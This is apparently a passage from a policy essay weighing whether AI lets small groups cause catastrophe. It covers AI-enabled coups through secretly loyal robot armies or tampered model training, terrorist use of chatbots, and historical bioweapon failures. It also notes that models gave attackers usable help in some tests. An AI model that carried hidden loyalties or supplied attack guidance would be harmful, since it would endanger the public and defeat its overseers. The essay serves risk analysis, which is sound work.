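Plotters would not need to control the whole army. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup try to join whichever side they expect to win, because none of them wants to fight his own side. A tenth of the army can seize the radio station and the main government buildings and announce that the generals support the new regime. Most soldiers may hate this, but they cannot safely ask one another what they think, and when nobody objects, each goes along with the new regime. Davidson told AXRP that 10 per cent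 of a robot army, secretly loyal to the plotters, might be enough in the same way, provided the other 90 per cent were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

Many coups kill nobody, and a bloodless coup would not meet any of the death thresholds used in this debate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. Davidson and his co-authors answer the second question fairly well, since strikes and civil disobedience lose their force when machines can do the strikers' jobs. History is a better guide than theory to how the influence becomes harmful. Governments committed the worst mass killings of the twentieth century, and they needed many thousands of soldiers, police officers and clerks to do it. A ruler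 who no longer needed such people could order killing on a scale that no small group could match.

Very few people could ever be in this position. For 20 such people to be as dangerous as the 100,000 individuals in the earlier example, each would have to be about 5,000 times as likely to cause a catastrophe as one of those individuals. This is conceivable, because nearly all of the 100,000 would fail, while the 20 would have the best AI in the world.

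Sceptics doubt that it would get that far. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about global risks, Zershaaneh Qureshi asked Hadshar whether checks and balances would prevent this, and whether the argument needed extreme assumptions about how fast AI will improve. The second question is the stronger objection, because a leader gains most when his AI is far ahead of everyone else's. If courts, opposition parties and rival companies have models nearly as good, he loses much of that advantage. Checks and balances are less reassuring, since 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient.

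In other replies, the danger comes from outsiders. A reader of *AI-Enabled Coups* was just as afraid of hackers, who might impersonate a trusted official or secretly alter how a company trains its models. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to take this threat seriously. Unlike a bomb, a cyberattack can give the attacker control of an automated army as well as destroy it. A state that replaced its soldiers with machines might therefore be stronger against ordinary enemies but more vulnerable to a small team of very good hackers.

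*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that such coups have become a nearer prospect. Its author thinks that models like Mythos shrink the "minimum viable coalition", the smallest group that could cause targeted disruption at a decisive moment, and expects open models to gain similar capabilities eventually. But disruption is a long way from taking over a country, and armies still consist mostly of people. The post makes a stronger argument about who controls access to these models. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and others early access to Mythos so that they could repair their systems. The post calls this sensible, but objects that one private company was choosing who could defend themselves.

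### Why owning most compute may not be enough

The most serious objection to this view is that using a model someone else has trained and published doesn't require owning much compute. An attacker needs a certain amount of compute, and the five companies' 71 per cent share does not show how much is left for others. At the end of 2023 OpenAI, which had already released GPT-4, used the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s for all its work. Two years later that amount was less than 1 per cent of the world's working total.

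The amount of compute outside the five companies is also growing, even as their share rises. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Even if everyone else's share had fallen from 37 to 29 per cent in that one year, their compute would have more than doubled. Efficiency gains let them do more with the compute they have, though the richest actors benefit as well.

Proponents of the concentration view can reply that an attacker with a good model still faces defenders with better ones. This reply is strong if the defenders can use their lead in time, for instance by repairing software before anyone attacks it. It is weaker if one successful attack is enough to cause the catastrophe, because the defenders' advantage must then hold at every target, including those whose owners have little money and no access to the best models.

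Renting compute to others is a big part of the large owners' business, and Epoch AI notes that their cloud services host open-weight models alongside models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

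## The view that skill, materials and organisation still set the limit

A small group can already download a good model and rent the machines to run it. People who hold the third view accept this but doubt it brings the group much closer to causing a catastrophe. The group still has to find materials, learn to handle them, keep its members together and avoid the police.

### Why terrorists prefer simple weapons

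Terrorists have seldom used cutting-edge technology. More often they find a new use for something ordinary, as the Provisional IRA did in the 1970s with a cheap Swiss timer that reminded motorists about parking meters. In an August 2026 analysis for CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian attribute this conservatism to the risks of trying something new. A new type of bomb that does not go off wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group, and testing it first gives the police more chances to notice. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

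The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin, whose theory Broekaert and Clarke summarise, expects violent extremists to adopt technologies that are cheap, simple to use and on sale to anyone. The man who attacked New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 scouted the area with smart glasses but killed people with a pickup truck. Chatbots fit Cronin's description very well, so her theory predicts that terrorists will use them, but not that they will use them to build complicated weapons.

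Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". They think it will matter a great deal in fraud and in running a group day to day, and that its help with planning will make low-level attackers modestly more competent. Untrained attackers often fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, and advice from a model does not fix those problems. They do not expect friendly governments to make up for these weaknesses either. Iran might give AI tools to the militias it supports, but sponsors usually prefer limited attacks that they can deny, and a militia with advanced AI might develop capabilities its sponsor does not want it to have.

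Sceptics can also point to earlier warnings. On the eve of the Iraq war in 2003, Tony Blair told Parliament that terrorism and weapons of mass destruction together threatened the British way of life. In 2009 Barack Obama warned of terror from "a few key strokes on the computer". Yet nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, and many terrorists in the following years used knives and vehicles. This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because a group in 2009 would have had to recruit skilled hackers, while a group today can download a model that does some of the hackers' work.

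### Defending materials instead of restricting models

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through society much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They think nobody can build a model that is impossible to misuse, because whether a request is harmful often depends on information the model does not have. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether the email is for phishing or marketing. They conclude that the better defences are "downstream" of the model, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training.

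The downstream defences against biological weapons are checks on people who try to obtain dangerous materials and equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor think bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about such weapons is already online. They expect defences against existing bioterrorists to work against those who use AI. They oppose most attempts to limit who can have powerful AI, including bans on open weights. They think such limits are nearly impossible to enforce and leave society dependent on a few models, so one leak or shared flaw could do great damage.

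This view is probably right about which defences will work, but existing ones may not be strong enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checks on buyers stop 99 of every 100 attempts. At ten attempts a year, about one gets through each decade. If AI raises the number of attempts to 100 a year, about one gets through each year, and the checks would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 to return the risk to its earlier level.

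In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers may be able to use AI sooner than the wider economy does. They expect economic change to be slow because companies take years to reorganise their work around a new tool, but an attacker does not have to wait for this. They also accept that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and see this as another reason to work on downstream defences, since restrictions on models would gain so little time. AI models have no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for a nuclear bomb, but biological attacks do, so Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. They admit that governments have a poor record of funding this kind of protection,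 which makes their argument less reassuring about the present than it first appears.

### What terrorists have done with chatbots

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research organisation, has looked for cases in which attackers used AI for operations and not just propaganda. Its *"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI* (October 2026) counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, and analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a part. In late August 2026, for instance, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack, and they allege that the suspect used AI in the "potential planning".

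In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), military analyst Ryan Brobst adds an attack in Las Vegas and one in Canada, and CSIS describes one in Delhi.

| Case | Type of attack | Reported use of AI | Basis for the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Vehicle bombing | ChatGPT, for help with the bomb | Police account |
| Delhi, November 2025 | Bombing | ChatGPT and YouTube, to learn about explosives | Investigators' charge sheet |
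| Canada, February 2026 | School shooting | ChatGPT, before the attack | Allegation |
| Montreal, August 2026 | Suspected plan for a school attack | AI, in possible planning | Police allegation |

All four cases are conventional attacks or plans for them. None of the reports shows that the attacker would have failed without AI, and the main suspect in Delhi reportedly learned from online videos as well. Chatbots are now so widely used that some plotters would use one even if it made no difference. For the same reason, the surge described in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) may partly reflect the growth in AI use among the general public.

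Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2025 of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI, and noted that the main public database of incidents relies on news reports. Known cases probably over-represent careless people who leave chat histories that police can find. Use of downloaded models is the hardest to count because no company can monitor it.

The most detailed evidence comes from Juelich's work on Boko Haram, based on 57 interviews with 27 former members. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* (2026), both main factions set up specialist units that put commanders' questions to AI systems and passed back the answers. Foreign jihadists trained selected commanders, with some 30 to 50 people in one session. Former members described more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks. One fighter said the group had once sent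 200 men and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

These are the recollections of former members, and the study neither measures how much AI helped nor claims that it enabled attacks that were otherwise impossible. Still, the recollections suggest that AI was of some use. Byman, who co-wrote the sceptical CSIS analysis, says in his editor's note to Juelich's article that Boko Haram used AI to make itself "more deadly". But the group already had camps, weapons and experienced fighters, and its lower ranks generally could not use the tools. An attack that needs 20 men instead of 200 needs far fewer people, but those 20 still belonged to a large organisation.

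Official statistics from Europe show no comparable change. *EU TE-SAT 2026* (Europol, 2026) records 45 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2025 and finds that most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small groups. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) reports that six people died in the 45 attacks, none of which caused mass casualties, and that about half failed or were stopped by the authorities. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and finds a threat that was "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed". Most of those reports appeared in 2025, however, so they provide little evidence about today's models.

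### Three different claims

Sceptics often treat three separate claims as one: that AI does not help much, that it helps but other factors still limit what small groups can do, and that capable people rarely want to cause mass death. Any one could be true without the others, and different evidence would refute each.

If AI does not help much, people who have it should do about as well as similar people who have only the internet. A controlled comparison on a real task could refute this, and the research group Active Site has run one in a laboratory. Testing models alone cannot settle the question. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, put questions to 27 models and judged that about a third of the responses would give an attacker usable help, but nobody tried to carry out what the models suggested. For conventional violence, the interviews with Boko Haram's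 former members are already evidence against the claim that AI helps little, but they don't show whether it would help with a biological weapon.

The claim about other limits is more plausible, but it is less comforting than it sounds. If a group has no way of getting a material it needs, better advice changes nothing. But many obstacles only make success less likely. Suppose a group has a 1 in 10 chance of getting the science right and, independently, a 1 in 100 chance of getting the materials. It needs both, so its chance of success is 1 in 1,000. If AI raises the first chance to 4 in 10, the overall chance quadruples to 4 in 1,000, even though materials are still the main obstacle and the group will almost certainly fail.

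Brobst argues that planning and knowledge matter a lot even for ordinary weapons. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed five people by his count, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He also compares the San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14, with the Paris attacks of 2015, which killed 130. He attributes the gaps largely to differences in knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can assist. If only deaths are counted, an improvement of that size would put an attack above California's threshold of 50 but far below the thousands in OpenAI's definition. Brobst probably overstates the role of information. The Oklahoma City bombers had military training, and Islamic State organised a team for Paris, whereas a married couple carried out the San Bernardino attack.

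Refuting the view that skill, materials and organisation still set the limit would take evidence of a small, untrained group using AI to do what previously took a large or experienced one. Governments need not wait for an attack to find out. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest asking trusted experts to test, with AI's help, whether existing controls have gaps. If the experts regularly got past the controls, the difficulty of obtaining materials would no longer be reassuring. A fall in the share of plots that fail through technical incompetence would be weaker evidence against the view.

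The claim about intent can hold even if AI is powerful. Byman and Subrahmanian note that most terrorist groups have shown little interest in biological weapons that could kill huge numbers of people. Even Islamic State has supporters it would not want to infect. The exceptions are cults such as Aum Shinrikyo, and nihilists who hate society and have no supporters to lose.

Police are increasingly worried about nihilists. Bartjan Wegter, the EU's counter-terrorism coordinator, told Cook that one online movement wants "violence for the sake of violence", and investigators from nine countries found about 4,340 web addresses linked to it. In Finland in 2025, a 16-year-old who stabbed three girls at his school wrote that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting". Wanting notoriety doesn't mean wanting to kill thousands, and teenagers like him have no laboratory training. But the claim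 about intent depends partly on the other limits holding. If AI let people skip that training, more people like him would be capable of such an attack.

Repeated attempts at mass killing by trained scientists would refute the claim about intent, as would a serious biological programme in a group with ordinary political aims. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* (2026) offers slight evidence of the second. It quotes Juelich as writing that some former Boko Haram members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. Considering such weapons is far short of having a programme, and she found that the group's use of AI remained conventional.

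### Did terrorists choose simple weapons?

The main reply to the sceptics is that terrorists may have stuck to simple weapons because complicated ones were too difficult. The CSIS explanation of their conservatism supports this reply. If groups avoid experiments because they lose lives, money and secrecy when one fails, a tool that prevents failures should make them more willing to experiment. A former Boko Haram fighter said much the same in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026): "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." His confidence may be misplaced. The Decoder reports that one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen died in training and eight made the jump.

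Some history supports the reply. Al-Qaeda put considerable resources into chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s but never demonstrated a serious capability. It sought these weapons as well as simpler ones, and succeeded only with the simpler ones. Terrorists also took up drones once the machines became cheap and easy to fly. Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, used one to drop a member into Punjab in 2023, and researchers cited by the German broadcaster DW believe that al-Qaeda's affiliate in Mali has used AI to help modify its drones.

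Drones are an imperfect precedent, however, because manufacturers did the difficult part and sold a finished machine. No company sells a finished biological weapon.

The reply is also weak where simple weapons were good enough. A group that wants publicity or a political concession can often get it with guns and bombs, and making a pathogen easier to produce would not give that group a reason to risk infecting its own supporters. The reply is right that the 80 per cent of attacks with guns and bombs does not prove terrorists would ignore complicated weapons if they became easy, but it does not show that AI has made them easy. It matters most for the few groups that already wanted such weapons.

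## What stopped earlier groups from causing mass deaths

Few groups outside government have made a serious attempt at a biological weapon. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, counts only two known efforts to produce one and spread it through the air, one by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the 1990s and the other by whoever posted anthrax letters to American politicians and news organisations in 2001. Neither caused mass deaths. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior American figures had predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. About 25 years after Aum's attacks, this had still not happened.

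How much AI changes this depends on why earlier attempts failed. A group that failed because nobody could explain something to it might succeed with a good model, but advice would not be enough for a group that failed because its scientists lied to its leader or because the police intervened.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s. Its founder, who renamed himself Shoko Asahara, first taught that his followers could avert the apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The turning point seems to have been the 1990 parliamentary election, when the cult spent millions of dollars campaigning and won hardly any votes. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in three other countries.

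Most of what outsiders know about the cult's biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, led the research. His team interviewed and wrote to former cult leaders, some of them on death row. The Japanese authorities had asked them little about biology, because only the chemical weapons had killed anyone.

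The cult had money and educated people. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, puts the cult's spending on biological weapons at about $10 million over six years. The head of the programme, Seiichi Endo, had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. But the cult chose to work with bacteria, first the kind that makes botulinum toxin and then the one that causes anthrax, while Endo's training was in viruses.

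In 1990 members of the cult drove trucks around the Tokyo area, spraying what was meant to be botulinum toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the police did not notice. Danzig's team estimated that the cult made about 450 tonnes of the liquid. Mice in the cult's own tests had shown no ill effects, and a member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but developed no symptoms. In 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax, partly from the roof of one of its buildings in a residential neighbourhood, and again there were no human victims. Neighbours complained of the smell and the police collected samples, but no one tested them until after the subway attack in 1995.

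Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's study, thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous form of either organism. Even if it had, he expects the cult would have struggled to grow it, members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it, and their crude equipment would have made few outsiders ill. If he is right, advice that solved any one of these problems would have left the others unsolved.

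The cult was also badly organised for research. About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the crimes, down to driving the trucks. This helped with secrecy, but CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that the same people often exaggerated the progress of their projects to please him. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that the cult punished failure harshly, which gave its members another reason to invent results. Asahara therefore had little chance of finding out that a weapon did not work.

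Even careless policing interrupted the cult's weapons work. In autumn 1990 the police arrested three of its leaders for fraud in a land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the cult took the arrests as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its laboratories. It did not resume serious biological work until 1992. Danzig's team called Japanese law enforcement "remarkably lax", but found that occasional police action made the cult shelve its weapons programmes several times.

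Aum had more success with chemical weapons. It released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 20 people in the two attacks. Danzig attributed the difference largely to practical skill. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said, whereas a trained chemist could work from instructions. The cult could also buy what it needed for sarin on the open market. Governments have since tightened controls on such chemicals, notably under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997.

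Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* reports that 13 people died and more than 5,500 were injured in Tokyo alone. California's threshold includes serious injuries, so the attack would have been large enough to meet it even if only 1 in 100 of the injured were seriously hurt. But the cult, which had thousands of members, millions of dollars and a nerve agent, killed about a quarter as many people as Breivik did with a bomb and guns.

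Aum's failures are only partly reassuring. Much of its trouble came from its own bungling, which another group might avoid, and it returned to biological weapons after every failure. Asahara himself concluded from the failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

### Smaller plots and a trained insider

In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had a large commune in Oregon, put salmonella in restaurant salad bars in the nearby town of The Dalles. They hoped to keep voters at home during a county election. *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination of restaurant salad bars* (1997), the medical investigation, counted 751 cases, most linked to ten restaurants. That was about 12 per cent of the town's population, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear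 and biological threats. According to George Washington University, 45 people were hospitalised. Nobody died.

The plot took few people and little expertise. Probably no more than a dozen of the commune's leaders knew about it or took part, according to Oxford University Press (2009), and they bought the bacteria from a commercial supplier. One of the main plotters was the nurse at the commune's clinic. The plot was easy partly because they chose a common illness that rarely kills healthy adults.

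They also got away with it for about a year. Health officials blamed restaurant staff with poor hygiene. CHDS's *Rajneeshee Bioterror Attack* quotes a government medical journal's account that officials had considered a deliberate attack but thought it unlikely. The truth came out only when the FBI investigated the commune for other crimes.

Food Safety News describes the salad bars as a trial run for contaminating the town's water shortly before the election. The commune had brought in homeless people to vote for its candidates. When it became clear that they would not be allowed to vote, the commune boycotted the election and dropped the larger plan, which no longer had a purpose, so no technical obstacle was needed to stop it. The journal's account differs slightly in saying that members admitted putting salmonella into a city water tank.

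Less is publicly known about al-Qaeda's anthrax effort. The 9/11 Commission found that Yazid Sufaat, a US-educated Malaysian, spent several months in 2001 trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar airport. Al-Qaeda lost its safe haven that autumn when the United States invaded Afghanistan, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat in December. Nobody has shown that he produced a usable weapon. With more time, he might have got further or spent years failing, as Aum did.

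The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010) quotes the department's summary, which traced the anthrax to a single batch of spores that Ivins had created and maintained. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed the FBI's science in 2011 and found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

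If the FBI was right, the attacker was one person who had nearly everything Aum lacked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that investigators credited him with expert knowledge and access to highly sophisticated equipment. He could work alone because the government had already paid for his laboratory and given him decades of practice, which brought his skill and equipment close to a state's.

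His low death toll doesn't show how many people he could have killed, because he may not have been trying to kill as many as possible. Two of the letters told their recipients to take penicillin.

### What a state could do

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, it lasted about 60 years and cost an estimated $35 billion, roughly 3,500 times what Aum spent. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a scholarly exchange about the book, cites a newspaper report that the programme made hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria and scores of tons of smallpox and plague. The programme also produced working bombs. But it failed to make weapons from genetically engineered organisms, which was its main project in its last two decades.

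The American programme, which had ended by the early 1970s, cost about $700 million over 27 years and left only a small arsenal. Iraq and South Africa spent far less, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley judges that neither ever had a working weapon capable of causing mass casualties.

The table compares the four non-state cases with the Soviet programme.

| Case | People | Money | Training | Time | Result | What limited it |
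|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, biological | About a dozen leaders, with helpers | About $10 million | A virologist and a doctor | Six years | No known victims | No dangerous strain, little practical skill, poor management, fear of the police |
| Rajneeshees, 1984 | About a dozen | Little | Nursing | Weeks of attacks | 751 ill, none dead | A mild agent and a narrow aim |
| Al-Qaeda, anthrax | At least one scientist | Unknown | A science education | Months in the laboratory | No known weapon | War and arrest |
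| Anthrax letters, 2001 | One, according to the FBI | His employer's laboratory | A career in anthrax research | Unknown | 5 dead, 17 ill | Delivery by post, and perhaps a limited aim |
| Soviet Union | Thousands | About $35 billion | Leading scientists, retrained for years | About 60 years | Large stockpiles and working bombs | Secrecy, political interference, poor coordination |

Among the smaller efforts, spending was a poor predictor of results. Aum spent millions and harmed nobody with biological weapons, while a dozen Rajneeshees spent very little and poisoned hundreds. The Soviet programme and the 2001 letters, the two cases that produced highly lethal material, both involved people with long experience in government laboratories. Two cases are too few to prove that such experience is necessary, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the fullest explanation of why it might be.

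### The argument that skill and organisation decide

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, thinks the main difficulty in making a biological weapon comes after acquiring the materials, because living organisms behave unpredictably. Handling them takes tacit knowledge, and a weapon takes several kinds of it, held by people who have to work closely together. In her view, analysts miss this because they reason from nuclear weapons, where the main obstacle is getting the material. Biological materials, equipment and published research are easier to get, so they wrongly conclude that biological weapons must be easy to make.

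Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes Vector, a Soviet laboratory that opened in the 1970s with some of the country's best virologists. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced colleagues from another laboratory teaching them. The Americans, who had started without such teachers, told her they needed about two decades to feel they knew enough.

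She also asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. At first he said it would be easy. She asked him to go through the work stage by stage, and at each stage he thought of something else they would have to know. By the end he had decided that it was not so simple. Former American scientists reacted the same way. Her questions may have nudged them towards that answer, but experts also commonly forget how much they once had to learn.

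Her clearest example of tacit knowledge comes from sapphire research rather than weapons. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western scientists could not match, and some in the West thought the Soviets were lying. The method involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union broke up, a Russian visited a British laboratory where the scientists used animal grease. He showed them that he ran the thread behind his ear or under his nose to pick up oil from his skin. After about a year of practice, the British could match the Soviet results.

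This example partly undermines her case, because anyone could have explained the trick in a sentence if they had realised it mattered. But the explanation would not have replaced the year of practice, and seeing the result themselves gave the British a reason to keep trying.

Philip Egert, one of the reviewers in the 2016 exchange, explains that her book divides tacit knowledge into two kinds, which fits this story. People could put the first kind into words, but they need to work directly with someone to discover what they have left out. The second kind is too unconscious or too complicated to explain, and people acquire it only by working together for a long time. A model that can discuss a user's failed attempt might supply some of the first kind, and researchers have begun testing this in trials with novices.

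In her account, organisation matters because scientists must share what they learn, and secrecy prevents this. Soviet officials kept teams apart, so one laboratory often could not use another's solutions. Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones. In South Africa, a dentist ran one of the programme's facilities because its director trusted him. Egert adds that Aum lost tacit knowledge when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security.

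The podcast's host objected that cults and dictatorships may simply be bad at managing scientists, so a better-run group could succeed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that any secret programme has to choose people for loyalty, which often means accepting less skill. This is convincing for a programme with hundreds of staff, but less so for three skilled friends who already trust one another.

Jacques Hymans, another reviewer in the Eden and colleagues exchange, made a more serious criticism. He thought the book never clearly defined success, and that its own evidence implied that a weapon for causing mass death is easier to make than one for the battlefield. An army needs accuracy, predictable effects and protection for its own troops, while someone who only wants to kill does not. Hymans cited a 1979 accident in which anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk. More than 60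 people died, and he wrote that tens of thousands might have died if the wind had been blowing towards the town. By the book's account, the Soviets did not begin large-scale tests of their anthrax weapon until years later.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that a footnote in the book defines a working weapon as one that can produce mass casualties when delivered, and that Sverdlovsk was an accident with an agent still under development. This answers the complaint about definitions, but the deaths count towards a catastrophe threshold whether or not an army would have accepted the weapon. Still, the accident gives little reason to think a small group could do the same, because only a very large state programme had been able to make that anthrax in that quantity.

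Technology has also changed since the programmes she studied. Lynn Eden, who introduced the exchange, asked whether the argument would still hold with new methods of gene editing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's general answer is that new tools bring new problems, which take skill to solve. Libya and Iraq both obtained centrifuges for enriching uranium, but inspectors later found them still in their crates because nobody knew how to use them. She did not rule out that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but thought it would depend on who was using it. Unlike a centrifuge, though, a chatbot can try to teach people how to use it.

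### The Norwegian bomb

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey take the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which the research institute RAND published in 2025. They argue that safety assessments of AI models create a false sense of security by assuming that biological weapons require tacit knowledge.

Brent and McKelvey's main example is Breivik, who made the explosive for his Oslo bomb by himself. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay about their RAND paper, they find him instructive because he had no real scientific training and learned mostly from the internet, yet did work for which written instructions were not enough. He had to choose between alternatives, work around practical constraints and repeatedly solve problems he had not expected. Brent and McKelvey claim the operations he described were easily more complex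 than the laboratory techniques for working with animal viruses.

They don't deny that practical know-how matters, but they propose breaking it down into separate capabilities and argue that words can convey each one. Their list of "elements of success" that a language model could describe draws on Breivik's case and on past efforts to document how scientists construct viruses. They also report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus, though a user could still fail when following accurate guidance.

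Breivik's case is good evidence that an untrained person working alone can finish a long and difficult technical project. He had no teacher or colleagues, and he did it before modern chatbots existed. His case is a reason to doubt that inexperience alone will stop such people.

But chemicals, unlike pathogens, do not die, mutate or compete with other organisms, so success with explosives is little evidence of success with pathogens. Aum is a more useful comparison because the same leaders, with the same money, pursued both chemical and biological weapons. They made sarin that killed people, but their biological agents apparently harmed nobody. The comparison is imperfect because the head of the biological work had the wrong speciality, but it controls for much more than a comparison between Breivik and a hypothetical virologist.

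A single success is also weak evidence of how many others failed. Breivik's notes would read the same if 99 out of 100 people who tried to build such a bomb had given up, injured themselves or been caught, or if half of them had succeeded. To estimate the chance of success, Brent and McKelvey would need to know about the failures, most of which never become public.

Another weakness of the notes is that Breivik wrote them as part of a manifesto meant to teach and encourage followers, so he had reasons to make himself look capable and the task look achievable. The same manifesto recommended biological weapons, particularly anthrax. As Bleek points out, no evidence has emerged that Breivik obtained the bacterium or any way to produce and spread it. He may never have tried. Still, Breivik is cited as evidence that determination can replace training, and he used a bomb and guns instead of the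 biological weapon he wanted.

Brent and McKelvey could fairly reply that their critics rely on very few cases too. If Aum, al-Qaeda and the 2001 letters count as three serious attempts with highly lethal agents, and each had a 1 in 5 chance of killing thousands, there was still about an even chance that all three would fall short (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The number of failures alone therefore proves little. The extent of Aum's failure is more informative, because the group was not close to success at any stage. Danzig and his co-authors nonetheless warned against taking comfort from such groups' failures. In a newspaper column excerpted in CNAS (2011), they compared the situation to Russian roulette, because many such groups turn out to be harmless but some do not.

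Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If tacit knowledge means only what nobody can put into words, Brent and McKelvey are right that a lot of practical know-how does not qualify. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that tacit knowledge has slowed even the best scientists, if the term includes everything people learn by practice. AI's effect depends on how much time and failure good advice can save a person who still has to do the work, which can't be judged from Breivik's bomb or Aum's failure.

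### What advice could have changed

Advice could remove some of the obstacles in these histories but not others. In the table, advice means help from a patient expert who is always available and always right. No real model is that good, so the table shows the most that advice alone could do.

| Obstacle | Where it appeared | Could advice remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in knowledge that an expert could explain | Aum, Iraq | Yes |
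| No colleague to ask, because of secrecy | Soviet Union, Iraq | Yes, where the adviser can replace the colleague |
| No dangerous strain | Aum | No, because someone still has to supply it |
| Too little hands-on practice | Aum, and new staff at Vector | No, though it might shorten the learning |
| Equipment that worked badly | Aum | No, because people still have to build and test it |
| Invented results and fear of the leader | Aum, Iraq, Soviet Union | No |
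| Arrests, fear of raids, and war | Aum, al-Qaeda | No |
| An aim that did not require mass deaths | Rajneeshees, perhaps the 2001 attacker | No |

Advice could not remove most of the obstacles, but counting them would be misleading, because some mattered more than others and a different group might face only one or two. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley shows that secrecy damaged state programmes by cutting scientists off from one another. If a model could replace some of those colleagues, a small group would lose less by working in secret.

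Better advice would probably not have been enough for Aum. The cult sprayed its toxin despite evidence that it did not work. Endo might have learned more from a good adviser than from his own training, but he would still have needed a dangerous strain, a lot of practice and the courage to tell Asahara that the programme was failing.

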